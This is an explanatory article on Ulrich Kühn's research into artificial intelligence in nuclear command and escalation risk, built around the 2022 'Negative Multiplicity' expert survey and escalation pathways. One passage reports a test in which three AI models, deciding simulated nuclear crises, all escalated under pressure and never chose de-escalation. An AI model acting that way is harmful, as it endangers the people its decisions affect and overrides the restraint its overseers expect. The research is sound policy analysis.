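# Ulrich Kühn on artificial intelligence, nuclear command and the risk of escalation

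## Ulrich Kühn's work and the nuclear problem it addresses

Ulrich Kühn is a German political scientist who works on arms control, nuclear policy and European security. He heads the research area on arms control and emerging technologies at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) in Hamburg. He studies artificial intelligence as one of several new military technologies that could make a nuclear crisis harder to control. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), reported. They want AI partly to speed up decisions.

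Kühn studied history and German literature in Bonn and peace research in Hamburg, where he also earned his doctorate. He has worked for the German Federal Foreign Office, the Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. He was a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, in 2016 and 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Ulrich Kühn* page. He also founded the Deep Cuts Commission, in which German, Russian and American experts develop proposals for nuclear arms control.

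Sources differ on whether Kühn still holds his post in Hamburg. The Carnegie Endowment's *Ulrich Kühn* page describes him as a former nonresident scholar and puts the Hamburg post in the past tense too. But IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* page, which includes staff publications from as late as October 2026, lists him as head of the research area. Carnegie most likely uses the past tense only because his tie to Carnegie has ended. In autumn 2025 he also became an associate of Managing the Atom, a nuclear policy project at Harvard's Belfer Center. Associate status there always lasts one year, according to IFSH's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*.

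The research area's main project has the same name as the area. The German Federal Foreign Office, which negotiates arms control agreements, has funded it since 2019. Kühn leads the second phase, which began in January 2023, with his colleague Moritz Kütt. The ministry's funding for the first phase paid for *Negative Multiplicity* (2022), a survey of experts on twelve military technologies by Marina Favaro, Neil Renic and Kühn. It is Kühn's most detailed work on AI and was intended for officials as well as scholars.

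### From warning to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, computers and links by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes two jobs for it: to make sure that authorised orders take effect, and to guard against accidental or unauthorised use. The two pull against each other, since every extra check that prevents a mistaken launch also slows down an intended one. States arrange the steps differently and keep much of the detail secret. The American sequence is the most public, and it runs roughly like this:

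1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Radars on the ground detect the missile or its warheads later, once they rise above the horizon.
2. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals show a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading. They compare one kind of sensor with another and take the political situation into account.
3. Senior commanders brief the president in an emergency conference and go through response options that planners prepared long before.
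4. The president picks an option or decides to wait. An order needs a code that proves who is giving it, but it does not need anyone else's consent.
5. A command centre turns the order into a short coded message and sends it over several channels to missile crews, submarines and bombers. The crews check the codes and launch.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that or less. Detecting the attack, assessing it and gathering advisers take some of that time, and transmitting the order and launching the missiles take more. A president who wanted to fire the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads reached them might have ten minutes to decide, possibly fewer. Kütt and Sharon Weiner of American University have turned this decision into a virtual-reality exercise, the Nuclear Biscuit,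 named after the card that carries the president's codes.

However, the deadline depends partly on policy. It applies to a leader who plans to launch before impact. A state with submarines hidden at sea can wait, find out what has happened and still retaliate.

AI could be used at almost every step. Early-warning software would sort satellite and radar signals during detection and assessment. Commanders advising the leader would use decision support, which is software that sorts information or proposes options to a human who decides. Favaro and colleagues give the example of quick simulations that recommend courses of action, and note that such tools can sometimes replace human perception and judgement as well as assist them. In communications, AI could help defend networks against intruders, and an adversary could use it to fake sensor data or messages. AI could also help weapons find and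 strike their targets. Faked video or audio might reach a leader from outside the chain, through the news or social media.

The promise and the difficulty are easiest to see in early warning. No state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so software has to learn from tests and simulations, and when an event is this rare, even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a detector never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in ten thousand, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If a second detector with the same error rate and unrelated faults must confirm each alarm, false double alarms fall to one day in a hundred million, and about 99 of every hundred double alarms are real. (The figures are invented, but the logic holds for any rare event.) The improvement depends on the two detectors being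 independent. A single program that reads both streams, and misreads both in the same way, would lose much of this benefit.

Human checks have caught false alarms in the past. In November 1979 computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, found no missiles and ended the alert. Software that compared these sources faster could leave more time for such checks, and Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argued that AI in early warning could help to prevent escalation if people understood the risks better. Commanders could also use the time saved to launch sooner. Which happens depends on procedure and on what commanders want from the system.

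Problems with decision support are harder to spot, because the output is advice and there may be nothing to check it against in the time available. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability*, part of a 2026 journal roundtable, lists hallucinations, false statements a model makes up, as one way an AI decision aid could fail. It also warns that some new technologies could make leaders overconfident in a crisis, though it predicts that others will help stability.

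Governments are least willing to hand the launch order itself to a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US general Shanahan (2025) saw a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. Such a rule protects only the end of the decision process. Fersen (2026) pointed out in *Der Mensch am Schlüssel reicht nicht*, a German commentary, that missile officers can carry out an authentic order that rests on a false picture of the situation.

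C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and covers these functions across a whole military, nuclear or not. NC3 overlaps with it but is much narrower. The 2022 survey asked experts about "AI for C4ISR", so their answers do not necessarily apply to AI in nuclear command. The wider category is still relevant because SIPRI warns that military AI with no nuclear role may also change the conditions in which leaders make nuclear decisions.

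### Two kinds of stability, three kinds of escalation

Favaro, Renic and Kühn use "stability" in a narrow, Cold War sense. Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Arms race stability is the absence of incentives for a state to enlarge or improve its nuclear forces. Other authors divide strategic stability differently, which makes claims about it hard to compare between studies. *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (2022), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, for example, pairs crisis stability with "deterrence stability".

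In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, lists several reasons a leader might strike first. The leader may want to head off a dangerous capability that an adversary is acquiring, save the regime, win an important victory or force the other side to do something. Crisis stability depends mostly on two other motives in the list, both of which are stronger when warning times are short. A leader may believe that an attack is already coming and want to strike before it arrives, or may fear that the country's own weapons will not survive unless it strikes first.

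A technology can be bad for arms race stability but good for crisis stability. If AI makes mobile missile launchers much easier to find, their owner has a reason to build more of them and, in a crisis, to fire early, so both kinds of stability suffer. If the owner puts missiles on submarines instead, the pressure to fire early eases. But wanting those submarines still counts against arms race stability as defined above, because it means wanting better nuclear forces.

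Escalation means that a conflict becomes more intense or spreads, and scholars commonly sort it by what its authors intended.

- Deliberate escalation is a step that a leader takes in order to raise the stakes. An example is a single nuclear strike by the losing side in a conventional war, in the hope that the enemy will stop and not dare to answer.
- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect it to escalate the conflict. One side bombs a radar to protect its aircraft, for instance, and the other side, which also relies on that radar for nuclear warning, concludes that a nuclear attack is about to begin.
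- Accidental escalation starts from an event that nobody in authority chose. In March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Pakistan did not retaliate, but in a worse week it might have.

These categories can overlap. A leader who orders a launch because of a false warning acts on purpose, but the warning was an accident. Harold Trinkunas, speaking in the Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026), used only two groups, one for calculated use and one for accidental use or inadvertent escalation. He saw a role for new technology in calculated use too, because it could give one nuclear-armed state a new advantage in a crisis. Most of the concern about AI, however, is about accidental use and inadvertent escalation. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a report on the views of the five recognised nuclear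 powers, traces the danger to miscalculation and misperception, which may come from system failures, vulnerabilities or misuse.

### Which of Kühn's texts deal with AI

Kühn has written a great deal about nuclear weapons but rather little about AI in nuclear command, and most of his work on AI is co-authored. *Negative Multiplicity* is the main text. Four of the twelve technologies it covers are uses of AI, in C4ISR, weapons, cyber operations and information warfare. No title in the list of books and journal articles on IFSH's *Dr. Ulrich Kühn* page mentions AI.

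Kühn has written more about escalation, and this work concerns NATO, Russia and the decisions of political leaders. It includes *Preventing Escalation in the Baltics* (2018), a Carnegie report, and "The Fall Crisis of 2022" (2025), an article on why Russia did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In 2026 he and Philipp Fischer added a timeline of that crisis. These texts are useful for thinking about AI because they describe the situations in which a warning system or a decision aid would have to work, but they are not evidence of how such a system would perform.

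Kühn's work on regulation mostly covers arms control in general and emerging technologies as a group. It includes two articles written with Heather Williams, "Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia" (2024) and "Governing the Impact of Emerging Technologies" (2025). In an interview with a European network of arms control institutes, Kühn (2019) rejected the idea that it was already too late to regulate technologies with both civilian and military uses.

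Other researchers have written the more specialised studies of AI inside the nuclear command chain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a project for the US State Department, examines the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems and proposes technical safeguards and confidence-building measures. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023) has a chapter on automating nuclear command. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, revisited Cold War thinking about inadvertent escalation and asked whether AI makes it more likely.

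## What the 2022 expert survey found about AI and crisis stability

Research on new military technologies tends to examine one technology or one kind of effect at a time. Favaro and colleagues thought this missed how technologies that emerge together might interact, so they asked one group of experts the same questions about twelve technologies. The experts expected AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare to make nuclear crises more dangerous, but they expected AI for C4ISR to make them slightly safer on balance.

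### How the survey worked

Besides the four uses of AI, the list covered two uses of quantum technology, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons (manoeuvrable and faster than five times the speed of sound), directed energy weapons such as lasers, physical and cognitive human enhancement, and synthetic biology. Thirty experts filled in the questionnaire between September and November 2021 and were paid a fee. Its format is adapted from a method that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, first devised for transport technology.

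The survey had 54 questions on each technology. Nine covered how mature it was in the United States, Russia and China in 2021 and how mature it would be in 2030 and 2040, six covered what was driving its development or holding it back, and 39 covered its impact. The experts answered the impact questions with a score from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent") and could explain each score in writing. The questions on nuclear stability covered American relations with Russia and with China, but not other nuclear rivalries such as that between India and Pakistan. In November the experts saw the first results in four small groups and gave more comments.

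The experts could skip questions, and the authors looked for people who felt able to judge at least five of the twelve technologies. The questionnaire had 576 questions with a numerical answer, 48 for each technology. The experts gave about 8,000 scores in total, an average of about 14 per question, so the result for a single technology reflects the views of perhaps half the group.

### Turning crisis stability into a score

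None of the questions asked directly whether a technology would tempt a leader to use nuclear weapons first. The authors asked instead about things that should affect the temptation. One question was whether the technology could deliver or enable a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys so much of the enemy's nuclear force that the enemy cannot retaliate effectively. Eight more came in pairs, each with a good and a bad direction:

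- how far the technology could improve or degrade NC3
- how far it could raise or reduce the availability and quality of information in a crisis
- how far it could lengthen or shorten the time for decisions
- how far it could increase or reduce situational awareness, meaning the leaders' grasp of what is going on around them.

A tenth question, about changing a decision maker's body or mind with implants, drugs or genetic modification, mattered mainly for human enhancement.

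The pairs make sense because the same technology can help in one use and harm in another. To sum up a technology, the authors compared its average strengthening score with its average weakening score. The following example uses invented numbers and gives every question the same weight to show how that might work for a program that analyses warning data.

| Effect in a crisis | Strengthening score | Weakening score |
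|---|---|---|
| NC3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Information | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Time to decide | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Situational awareness | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 3.38 | 2.63 |

The strengthening average is higher by 0.75, so the program counts as good for crisis stability, even though the experts in this example also expect it to leave leaders with less time. Subtracting one average from the other lets better information offset the lost time, when the two could be dangerous together. A leader with five minutes to act may hold back if the warning is vague. If the warning is detailed, convincing and wrong, the same leader has less reason to hold back and no time to find the mistake.

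The question about a disarming first strike causes a different problem, because it has no positive counterpart. Even if it were added to the weakening average as a fifth item and every expert gave it the maximum score of 5, that average would rise only to 3.1, and the program would still count as strengthening crisis stability. But a technology that made a disarming strike fully possible would create the incentive to strike first that crisis stability is supposed to exclude.

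Averages can also hide disagreement. A mean of 2.5 may come from 14 experts who all expect a moderate effect, or from seven who expect none and seven who expect a very large one. The study's annex gives the mean for each question, so readers can at least see the numbers behind the overall labels.

### The results for the four uses of AI

The survey also covered humanitarian principles, which are the moral and legal rules on the use of force, such as the duty to spare civilians, alongside the two kinds of nuclear stability. The net results for AI were as follows.

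| Use of AI | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISR | Strengthens | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Weapons | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Cyber operations | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Information warfare | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

The experts saw some benefits in the three uses with wholly negative results. AI weapons might help American allies deter larger Russian or Chinese forces, and AI in cyber defence might find weak points in NC3 before an attacker did. But they thought these benefits were smaller than the dangers, which included support for a disarming strike and attacks on command systems. They rated information warfare the worst of the four uses for crisis stability. They thought its main target would be the people around a leader, who are easier to reach than the nuclear command system.

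AI for C4ISR was the only one of the twelve technologies with a positive result for arms race stability. The experts thought it could help allied forces work together and give commanders a clearer view of events, which might reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. The humanitarian result was negative, although the experts' comments were mixed. They worried that biased or poorly tested systems could lead to civilian deaths and make it hard to say who was responsible.

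The word "strengthens" gives only the direction of the result, not its size. Favaro and colleagues describe AI for C4ISR as the most neutral of the twelve technologies, because its strengthening and weakening scores were close together on all three measures. With so few answers per question, a handful of different experts might have reversed the result. Synthetic biology also has a positive result for crisis stability, which is another reason for caution, because it is hard to see how engineered pathogens would calm a nuclear confrontation. Most of the crisis questions probably had little to do with them, and a small difference between low scores may have produced the positive result.

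The experts' written comments on AI for C4ISR were also less favourable than their scores. They expected Russia and China to try to catch up with a perceived American lead, which would intensify competition. They wrote that the effect in a crisis would depend largely on who had the technology and whether it worked as well as people hoped. The risks they listed included errors, hacking, over-reliance on the software and shorter decision times. Their comments seem to describe a technology that could greatly help or harm stability, rather than one with a mild benefit.

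### Why information warfare belongs with missiles and lasers

The researchers also used k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into groups, to find which technologies would have similar effects, whatever their technical basis. Each technology is a point positioned by its scores on the 48 numerical questions. The algorithm uses only these scores, not information about how the technologies work. The analyst chooses the number of groups, in this case five. The algorithm places that many centres at random, assigns each technology to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving.

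The algorithm put AI for C4ISR, weapons and cyber operations in one group. It put AI for information warfare in another, with hypersonic, anti-satellite and directed energy weapons, and the experts considered this second group the most harmful to crisis stability. The algorithm's output doesn't show why these four belong together, but the comments suggest it is because they could all leave a government unsure what is happening and afraid to wait. Anti-satellite weapons and lasers could blind the satellites that a country relies on for warning. Hypersonic weapons could destroy command systems deep inside its territory. Information warfare could confuse or divide the people who have to interpret the warning.

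In *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (King's College London, 2021), Favaro sorted technologies by effect under the headings "distort", "compress", "thwart" and "illuminate". The 2022 study instead derived its groups from the scores. One of its main conclusions is that technologies with similar effects need not be technically similar. This is true of the group that includes information warfare, but the other four follow technical lines quite closely: three uses of AI, two of quantum technology, two kinds of human enhancement, and synthetic biology by itself.

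AI for C4ISR was in the same group as AI weapons and AI cyber operations, and not with quantum technology for C4ISR, which has the same military purpose. The quantum group had a low score for harm to crisis stability, and the AI group had a middling one. The experts apparently viewed AI for C4ISR more like AI weapons than its positive label would suggest.

The statistical support for the groups is moderate. Twelve points are very few for 48 dimensions, and in such data all the points can seem about equally far apart. The authors checked for this and were reassured to find two distinct peaks in the distances. They also calculated a silhouette score, which compares how close each point is to its own group with how close it is to the next nearest group. The score was below 0.5, and the best possible value is 1. They judged the groups "reasonably compact and separate" while noting that no agreed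 threshold exists. Based on their count of the questions, the 48 scores seem to include the nine on maturity, so some technologies may have been grouped together partly because the experts expected them to be ready at the same time.

The authors call the overall pattern "negative multiplicity", which is their own conclusion and not something the experts said. It means that the expected effects of the new technologies are mostly harmful, come at the same time and are in some cases alike. The scores support each part of this. The net effect of the twelve technologies was negative, and the experts expected all of them to be usable on the battlefield in all three countries by 2040. The experts scored the technologies one by one, so the scores cannot show whether the technologies make each other worse. The authors base that idea on written comments about combined use, and they suggest testing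 it with scenarios and tabletop exercises.

### Can AI steady a crisis?

Work outside the survey also supports the favourable result on C4ISR. *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), a journal article by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, argued that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. It appeared some months before the experts received their questionnaires, and Williams later commented on a draft of *Negative Multiplicity*. Other authors have since proposed several ways this might happen.

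Faster early warning could save time, which Messmer thinks leaders could use to look for a way out of a crisis.

Christopher Ford, a former senior US arms control official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that AI decision support could help a president even if it provided no extra time. At present, a president has a few minutes to choose among ready-made attack options. With AI support, the president could ask to spare certain targets or add others, and see roughly what the military effect and the harm to civilians would be. Ford accepts that hours of discussion with experienced advisers would be better still, but a president facing a missile warning will not have those hours, so the fair comparison is with the present system.

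In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp add that AI could make second-strike forces, the weapons a state keeps for retaliation, more resilient. That would ease the pressure to fire early.

The survey covers these arguments only in part. Messmer's corresponds to the questions on decision time. Ford's is about the quality of a leader's options, which no question covered. Ford does not dwell on the risk that a tool that can design a strike with few civilian deaths might make striking look more acceptable. The only question related to resilient forces was about the threat to them, a disarming strike.

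There are also doubts about whether the software would work. Messmer warns that a model trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Such errors are harder to catch in neural networks, which learn patterns from data instead of following fixed rules, because people often cannot tell how the network reached its answer. Ford doubts that AI will be good at deterrence any time soon, because deterrence depends so much on the fears and moral judgements of the leaders on both sides.

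Technologies that improve situational awareness could lead to escalation even when the information they provide is accurate. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists provocation as one way this could happen. States can now collect information by penetrating an adversary's territory and networks, and an adversary who discovers this during a crisis may well see it as preparation for an attack. Respondents to the survey would have given the same technology a high score for situational awareness.

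#### Whose stability?

The most serious weakness of the favourable result is that much of the benefit may have been to one side. All thirty experts came from Western Europe and North America, and Favaro and colleagues found them through existing professional networks, not by random selection. The researchers acknowledge that many effects counted as positive because they would strengthen the United States or its allies against their rivals. The questionnaire also asked how far each technology could give the United States a military advantage over Russia and over China, but not how far it could give either country an advantage over the United States.

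An American expert might think AI that tracks mobile missile launchers improves situational awareness, while Moscow or Beijing would see it as a threat to its ability to retaliate. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a nuclear-armed state might respond to such a threat by diversifying its nuclear forces or adopting launch on warning, a policy of firing as soon as sensors report an incoming attack. Sethi (2026), an Indian specialist on nuclear strategy, lists four ways AI could harm nuclear deterrence, beginning with fears about whether second-strike forces would survive.

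Ford does not think it obvious who would gain the advantage overall. The United States relies heavily on submarines that hide in the open ocean, and AI might one day help Russia or China find them. Russian and Chinese submarines stay in defended waters closer to home, where there is less sea to search, and both countries also depend on mobile missiles on land. Ford also notes that finding a submarine matters much less if the navy that finds it cannot sink it. A survey with Russian and Chinese participants might have produced a worse result for AI in C4ISR, or just a differently distributed one.

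#### What has changed since 2021

The experts gave their answers before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts about AI were already unreliable. *Negative Multiplicity* cites a review of older military forecasts by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who found them less accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with mainly physical effects. AI for C4ISR falls in the less predictable group. *Negative Multiplicity* asks readers to treat the results as a record of what experts believed, not as objective reality.

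The survey's description of AI for C4ISR included software that recommends courses of action, but the experts probably did not picture today's language models. An Irregular Warfare Center article describes a test of three AI models in simulated nuclear crises. All three escalated under pressure, and none chose to accommodate the opponent, withdraw or de-escalate when the pressure was acute. The models were making the decisions themselves, so the test does not show what a human leader would do with their advice. The result is still a good reason not to apply a score from 2021 to a decision aid built on a language model.

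Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), used a chatbot to search for work published since 2022, the year of the survey, and found a predominantly negative view of AI in nuclear weapons systems. The method is rough, and Lin left out articles by the US military or about its views, which might have been more positive. According to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the dangers raised most often include machine miscalculation, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the loss of points at which people could stop an escalation. But when the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, questioned researchers whose work on emerging technologies it funds, some saw too little evidence that these technologies have fundamentally altered nuclear strategy.

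A more recent survey allows a rough comparison. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI. The respondents leaned against putting AI into nuclear command and control, where they most feared an accident. Fifty-four per cent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

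The 2022 survey covered C4ISR in general, not nuclear command specifically, so this apparent reversal may not be a real one. The two areas overlap in practice because, as Shanahan notes, many non-nuclear networks and sensors feed into the nuclear system or could connect to it. On military AI more broadly, the two groups held fairly similar views. The 2026 respondents named decision support as one of the biggest opportunities and decision cycles too fast for human command as the biggest risk. The experts surveyed in 2021 had likewise hoped for clearer information and worried about shorter decision times. The newer survey does not make up for the missing Russian and Chinese views, since 87 per cent of its respondents work or have worked for the US government.

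## How a crisis could escalate without anyone intending it

The survey scores show the direction in which each technology might push a crisis, but not how the crisis would escalate. The experts' written comments, which Favaro and colleagues edited and printed in an annex, are more useful for that. The comments on AI describe four main routes: people trust faulty output, leaders run out of time, an attack or intrusion threatens nuclear command, or false information misleads the people around a leader. The experts gave no probabilities for these routes and mostly did not state the assumptions each depends on.

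### Faulty output and automation bias

The experts thought that errors in AI for C4ISR, hacking, or inputs designed to fool the software could lead to miscalculation through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Suppose a program combines satellite images, radio intercepts and reports of troop movements, and estimates a high probability that a rival is preparing to attack. Several of the reports trace back to one mistaken source, but the program counts them as separate evidence. An officer passes the estimate on, and a commander puts forces on alert. The rival notices and raises its own alert level, which then looks like proof that the estimate was right.

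This sequence ends in nuclear use only if the program is wrong about something important, the people reading its output believe it, nothing contradicts it in time, and a leader responds with force. The last two conditions are the most doubtful. In 1979 officers checked other sensors, which contradicted the false attack data. Staff at a warning centre also have good reason to be sceptical, because every past alarm of a nuclear missile attack has been false.

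Automation bias is more plausible in the routine sorting of intelligence, where the software is usually correct and checking all of its work would defeat the purpose of using it. A mistake at that stage could shape what leaders believe days before any alarm.

### Why the same alarm is more convincing in a crisis

What leaders already believe affects how much an alarm should worry them. The following example uses invented figures and does not come from Kühn or the survey. A detector has a sensitivity of 99.9 per cent, meaning that it reports 999 of every 1,000 real attacks. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards:

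P(attack | alarm) = 0.999*p* / (0.999*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

| Chance of attack before the alarm | True alarms per 10,000 occasions | False alarms per 10,000 occasions | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | about 10 | about 9% |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 | about 10 | about 91% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, and only the number of real attacks among the occasions when it might sound is different. An officer who doubts an alarm in a quiet month but takes the same alarm seriously in a crisis is therefore reasoning correctly.

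Nobody can measure the chance of an attack in a particular crisis, so leaders have to estimate it from intelligence, from the rival's words and actions, and partly from their own fears. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000 but a leader believes it is 1 in 100, the leader will think an alarm is almost certainly real when it is probably false. A faulty intelligence rating could cause this mistake without affecting the warning system.

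A crisis may also make the detector less accurate. Forces disperse, exercise and jam each other's sensors, and software trained on peacetime data may not recognise the resulting signals. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 per cent while the prior chance of attack is 1 in 100, an alarm means only about a 50 per cent chance of attack. Operators who still trusted the peacetime false-alarm rate would put that chance at 91 per cent. Automation bias could also lead people to make the cruder error of reading "99.9 per cent" on the specification as the chance that any given alarm is true.

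Even if the figure of 91 per cent is correct, it does not determine what a leader should do, because a leader with submarines hidden at sea does not have to act immediately.

### Too little time, and weapons that may not survive

The experts wrote that less time for decisions could create "use-or-lose pressures", the fear that a country will lose its nuclear weapons unless it fires them first. AI could add to this fear by helping an adversary find targets and plan strikes faster. Each government may also hurry because it expects the other to, which can increase the pressure on both.

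The argument assumes that AI leaves leaders with less time, that they think much of their force is vulnerable, and that they would rather fire it than risk losing it. The second assumption is the weakest of the three for countries with hard-to-find submarines, but it is more convincing for a state with a small land-based force.

AI would not necessarily shorten the time available for decisions, since faster early warning might save some. The experts had mixed views on AI weapons that might speed up decisions, partly because they were unsure how reliable the information would be.

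### Attacks and intrusions that reach nuclear command

The experts thought that AI-enabled long-range munitions and drone swarms, combined with other measures, could support a disarming first strike, hit important NC3 targets or kill a country's leaders. AI cyber operations could strengthen such an attack, or corrupt and disable the systems that gather information in a crisis. They also warned of accidents if operators misunderstood what their software had started or gave up too much control over it.

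Inadvertent escalation starts with a smaller aim than disarming an enemy, which would be deliberate escalation. For instance, an intruder may only want to spy on a conventional command network. If the network also carries nuclear orders, the victim may conclude that the intruder is preparing to block its retaliation.

Johnson describes a case in which a third party attacks a state's nuclear command system under a false flag, and the victim mistakes the attack for the start of a strike by its main adversary. The surveyed experts expected that AI could help attackers imitate someone else's methods, which would make the culprit harder to identify.

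For an intrusion to cause nuclear use, conventional and nuclear forces must share systems or appear to. The victim must also discover the intrusion, blame a nuclear-armed rival, decide that a nuclear attack is imminent and choose a nuclear response. The last step is the least plausible, because a government that finds malware can isolate the network, switch to a backup or contact the rival. But it might also raise its nuclear alert level, which would itself make the crisis more dangerous.

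It is also doubtful that a disarming strike is feasible, because it would have to destroy nearly all of a large and dispersed arsenal. But a leader can still feel pressure to fire early if they believe the adversary thinks such a strike would work.

### False information around the leader

The experts were more concerned about the people around a leader than about a fake launch order, which they did not think was a likely cause of nuclear war. A convincing video of a head of state ordering a strike would achieve nothing unless several verification measures also failed.

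A long disinformation campaign could leave national security officials divided over how serious a threat is and which sources to trust. It could also turn public opinion in favour of quick action. The experts thought an attacker might combine false information with a physical or cyber attack, to catch the target off guard or delay its response until it was too late. False information could therefore either hurry leaders or make them hesitate.

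This material might not outweigh secret intelligence, and the experts accepted that leaders might trust intelligence reports and internal briefings more than the news or social media. But a campaign could influence a leader without completely outweighing those sources. In the detector example, a leader who came to think the chance of an attack was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000 would react very differently to the next alarm.

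### How Kühn explains escalation

Kühn's own studies focus on military geography, alliance politics and what governments believe about each other. In *Preventing Escalation in the Baltics* (2018), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, he examined how Russia and NATO might end up at war over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Russia had more forces nearby and could reinforce them by rail. NATO had about 4,500 troops in four battlegroups in the Baltic states and Poland, and would have to bring most reinforcements by air or sea.

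In Kühn's main scenario for inadvertent escalation, Russia threatens to attack and NATO sends reinforcements as a precaution. NATO has to start early because its fastest force, of up to 13,000 troops, needs almost a week to deploy and the rest would take much longer. Russia mistakes the deployment for the start of an offensive and uses force first. If Russia then tries to cut the air and sea reinforcement routes, NATO may feel that it has to attack missiles and air defences on Russian territory. If the Russian government expects to lose the conventional war, it may turn to nuclear weapons.

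The report also covers deliberate and accidental escalation. Russia might seize a small part of eastern Latvia before NATO's battlegroup there could join the fighting. The battlegroup is based more than 200 kilometres from the border. A Russian jet might also accidentally crash into an American destroyer. Kühn was concerned about Russian propaganda aimed at Russian minorities. A local brawl might become a crisis in which the Kremlin felt domestic pressure to intervene, although most of the Baltic officials and experts he describes thought Russia's influence was limited.

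Kühn thought NATO could make war more likely by doing too little, which might tempt Moscow to test it, or by doing too much, which might confirm Moscow's fears. He therefore recommended deploying one American battalion, split between the three Baltic states, but no other large forces. He also called for better protection against disinformation and functioning crisis communication with Russia. None of his escalation pathways involves AI. The one that starts with propaganda resembles what the surveyed experts later wrote about information warfare, but Kühn was writing about Russian state-sponsored media.

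Kühn's *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (2025), by contrast, examines a crisis that did not escalate to nuclear use. In autumn 2022, parts of the US administration saw a heightened risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The Belfer Center's summary of Kühn's later article, *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (2026), gives the American intelligence estimate of this risk as "fifty percent or higher".

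He had already examined Russia's restraint in a German article, *Die nukleare Dimension des Ukraine-Kriegs* (2022). Mutual deterrence could explain why Russia and NATO avoided a direct war. It was less help in explaining Russian restraint towards Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed state pledged to defend it. Kühn considered several other reasons:

- Russia might have feared setting a precedent for nuclear use.
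- It might have worried about its reputation, especially with China and India.
- Nuclear weapons might have had little military value against troops spread along a front hundreds of kilometres long.

He could not show that any of these had influenced the Kremlin. He did find that Russian nuclear threats had kept Western governments from sending their own troops into the war, but had not stopped them from arming Ukraine and imposing sanctions.

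In the 2025 article, Kühn concluded that all the major theories could, in the absence of verifiable evidence, explain the outcome to some degree, but that deterrence and the international taboo against nuclear use stood out. He proposed a model that combines several causes and emphasises active efforts to prevent nuclear use, which could serve as a blueprint for future crises. The article's abstract does not mention AI, and the theories it lists are about rational calculation, norms and institutions.

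The 2022 crisis was about a decision Russia might have taken deliberately, so it is little guide to how leaders would handle a false alarm. The Americans had time to warn Moscow privately and to seek help from other governments. William Burns, then director of the CIA, thought that concerns raised by the Chinese and Indian leaders had made an impression on the Russians. A president who receives a missile warning does not have time for such diplomacy.

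### Does politics matter more than technology?

Some scholars think that the debate about emerging technology gives too much weight to machines and too little to rivalries between states. Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist whom Favaro and colleagues cite, made this case in "Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War? Bringing Geopolitics Back In" (2021). Kühn's work on the Baltics and Ukraine gives the objection some support, since he describes several paths to war, and several reasons for restraint, without mentioning AI.

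Favaro and colleagues partly agree, writing that the effects of new technologies depend on their social and political context, including the attitudes of politicians and military leaders. Johnson goes further, following a tradition of argument that technology contributes to war mainly through its political and psychological effects. On this view, a new weapon affects escalation only as far as it changes what states believe about the balance of power or about how an adversary would perform in battle.

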